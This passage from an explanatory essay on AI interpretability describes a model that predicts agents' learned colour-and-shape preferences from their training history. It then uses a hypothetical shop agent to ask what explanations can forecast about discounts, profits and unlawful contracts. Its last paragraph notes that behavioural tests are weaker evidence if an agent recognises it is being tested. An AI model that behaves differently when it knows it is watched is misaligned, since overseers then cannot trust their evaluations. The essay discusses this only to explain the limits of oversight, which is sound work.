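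The choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as if the objects were chess players, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of pairs that they had left out of the calculation (ignoring near-ties). They then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. In their model, each colour and shape has a value v, an object's value is the sum of the two, and the chance of reaching object A before object B is

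e^v(A) / (1 + e^v(A) + e^v(B))

The 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on an object raises its total value towards a fixed target and divides the increase between its colour and its shape.

A simplified example shows why training history matters. Suppose the target is 2, every value starts at 0, and colours and shapes learn equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, that object already has a value of 1 from being red, so red and ring share the missing 1 equally. Red rises to 1.5 and ring to 0.5, while cross stays at 1. If the agent is then offered a blue cross and a blue ring, it should reach the cross first about 51% of the time and the ring first about 31%, even though its latest training rewarded it for reaching a ring.

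Old values did persist in the real agents, and a familiar feature did slow the learning of a new one. Shapes also generally mattered more than colours. The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. The model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, but those pairs were also used to fit it. On training histories left out of the fitting, it did better than the alternatives tested, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the model may not yet capture the effects of order properly.

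Brown and Young's wider programme, developmental cognitive interpretability, aims to describe an AI's goals and beliefs with a few variables and predict how each stage of training changes them. It applies the intentional stance with better evidence about the system's goals. For the shop agent, it might have predicted that training for helpfulness would conflict with an instruction to make money. Nobody has yet shown that it works for language models, whose training has many more stages and whose possible goals aren't limited to a known list of colours and shapes.

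### The shop's four forecasts

No explanation of the network is enough to forecast the agent's exact sequence of actions, because that also depends on next month's messages and random draws. The owner can forecast the rate of discounts by knowing how the agent responds to requests and how often customers ask, provided that neither changes. Explanations become useful when something does change. The agent might give discounts because it tends to please customers, or because its notes are full of earlier discounts. Both explanations would fit a rate of one in five, but only the second implies that clearing the notes would lower the rate. The owner could test this by clearing the notes in a copy of the agent, without looking at the weights, as long as someone had thought of both explanations.

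To forecast the closing balance, it helps most to know what the agent tends to aim for, how competent it is, and how similar agents did in similar shops. An ability profile might have shown that the agent could calculate a margin, but not that it would price tungsten cubes without looking up their cost. Knowing how the network weighs pleasing customers against making money could have improved the forecast, but the forecaster would still have needed to anticipate the craze for cubes.

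If a tool can enforce a guarantee about the agent's behaviour, nobody needs to understand the model, but no simple check can identify unlawful contracts. Tests can at best show that the agent rarely agrees to such contracts, and they are weaker evidence if the agent recognises that it is being tested. To guarantee that it never agrees to one, an explanation of the model would have to cover every message anyone might send, so even the small error rate that Filan could accept for a laptop's gates would be too high.
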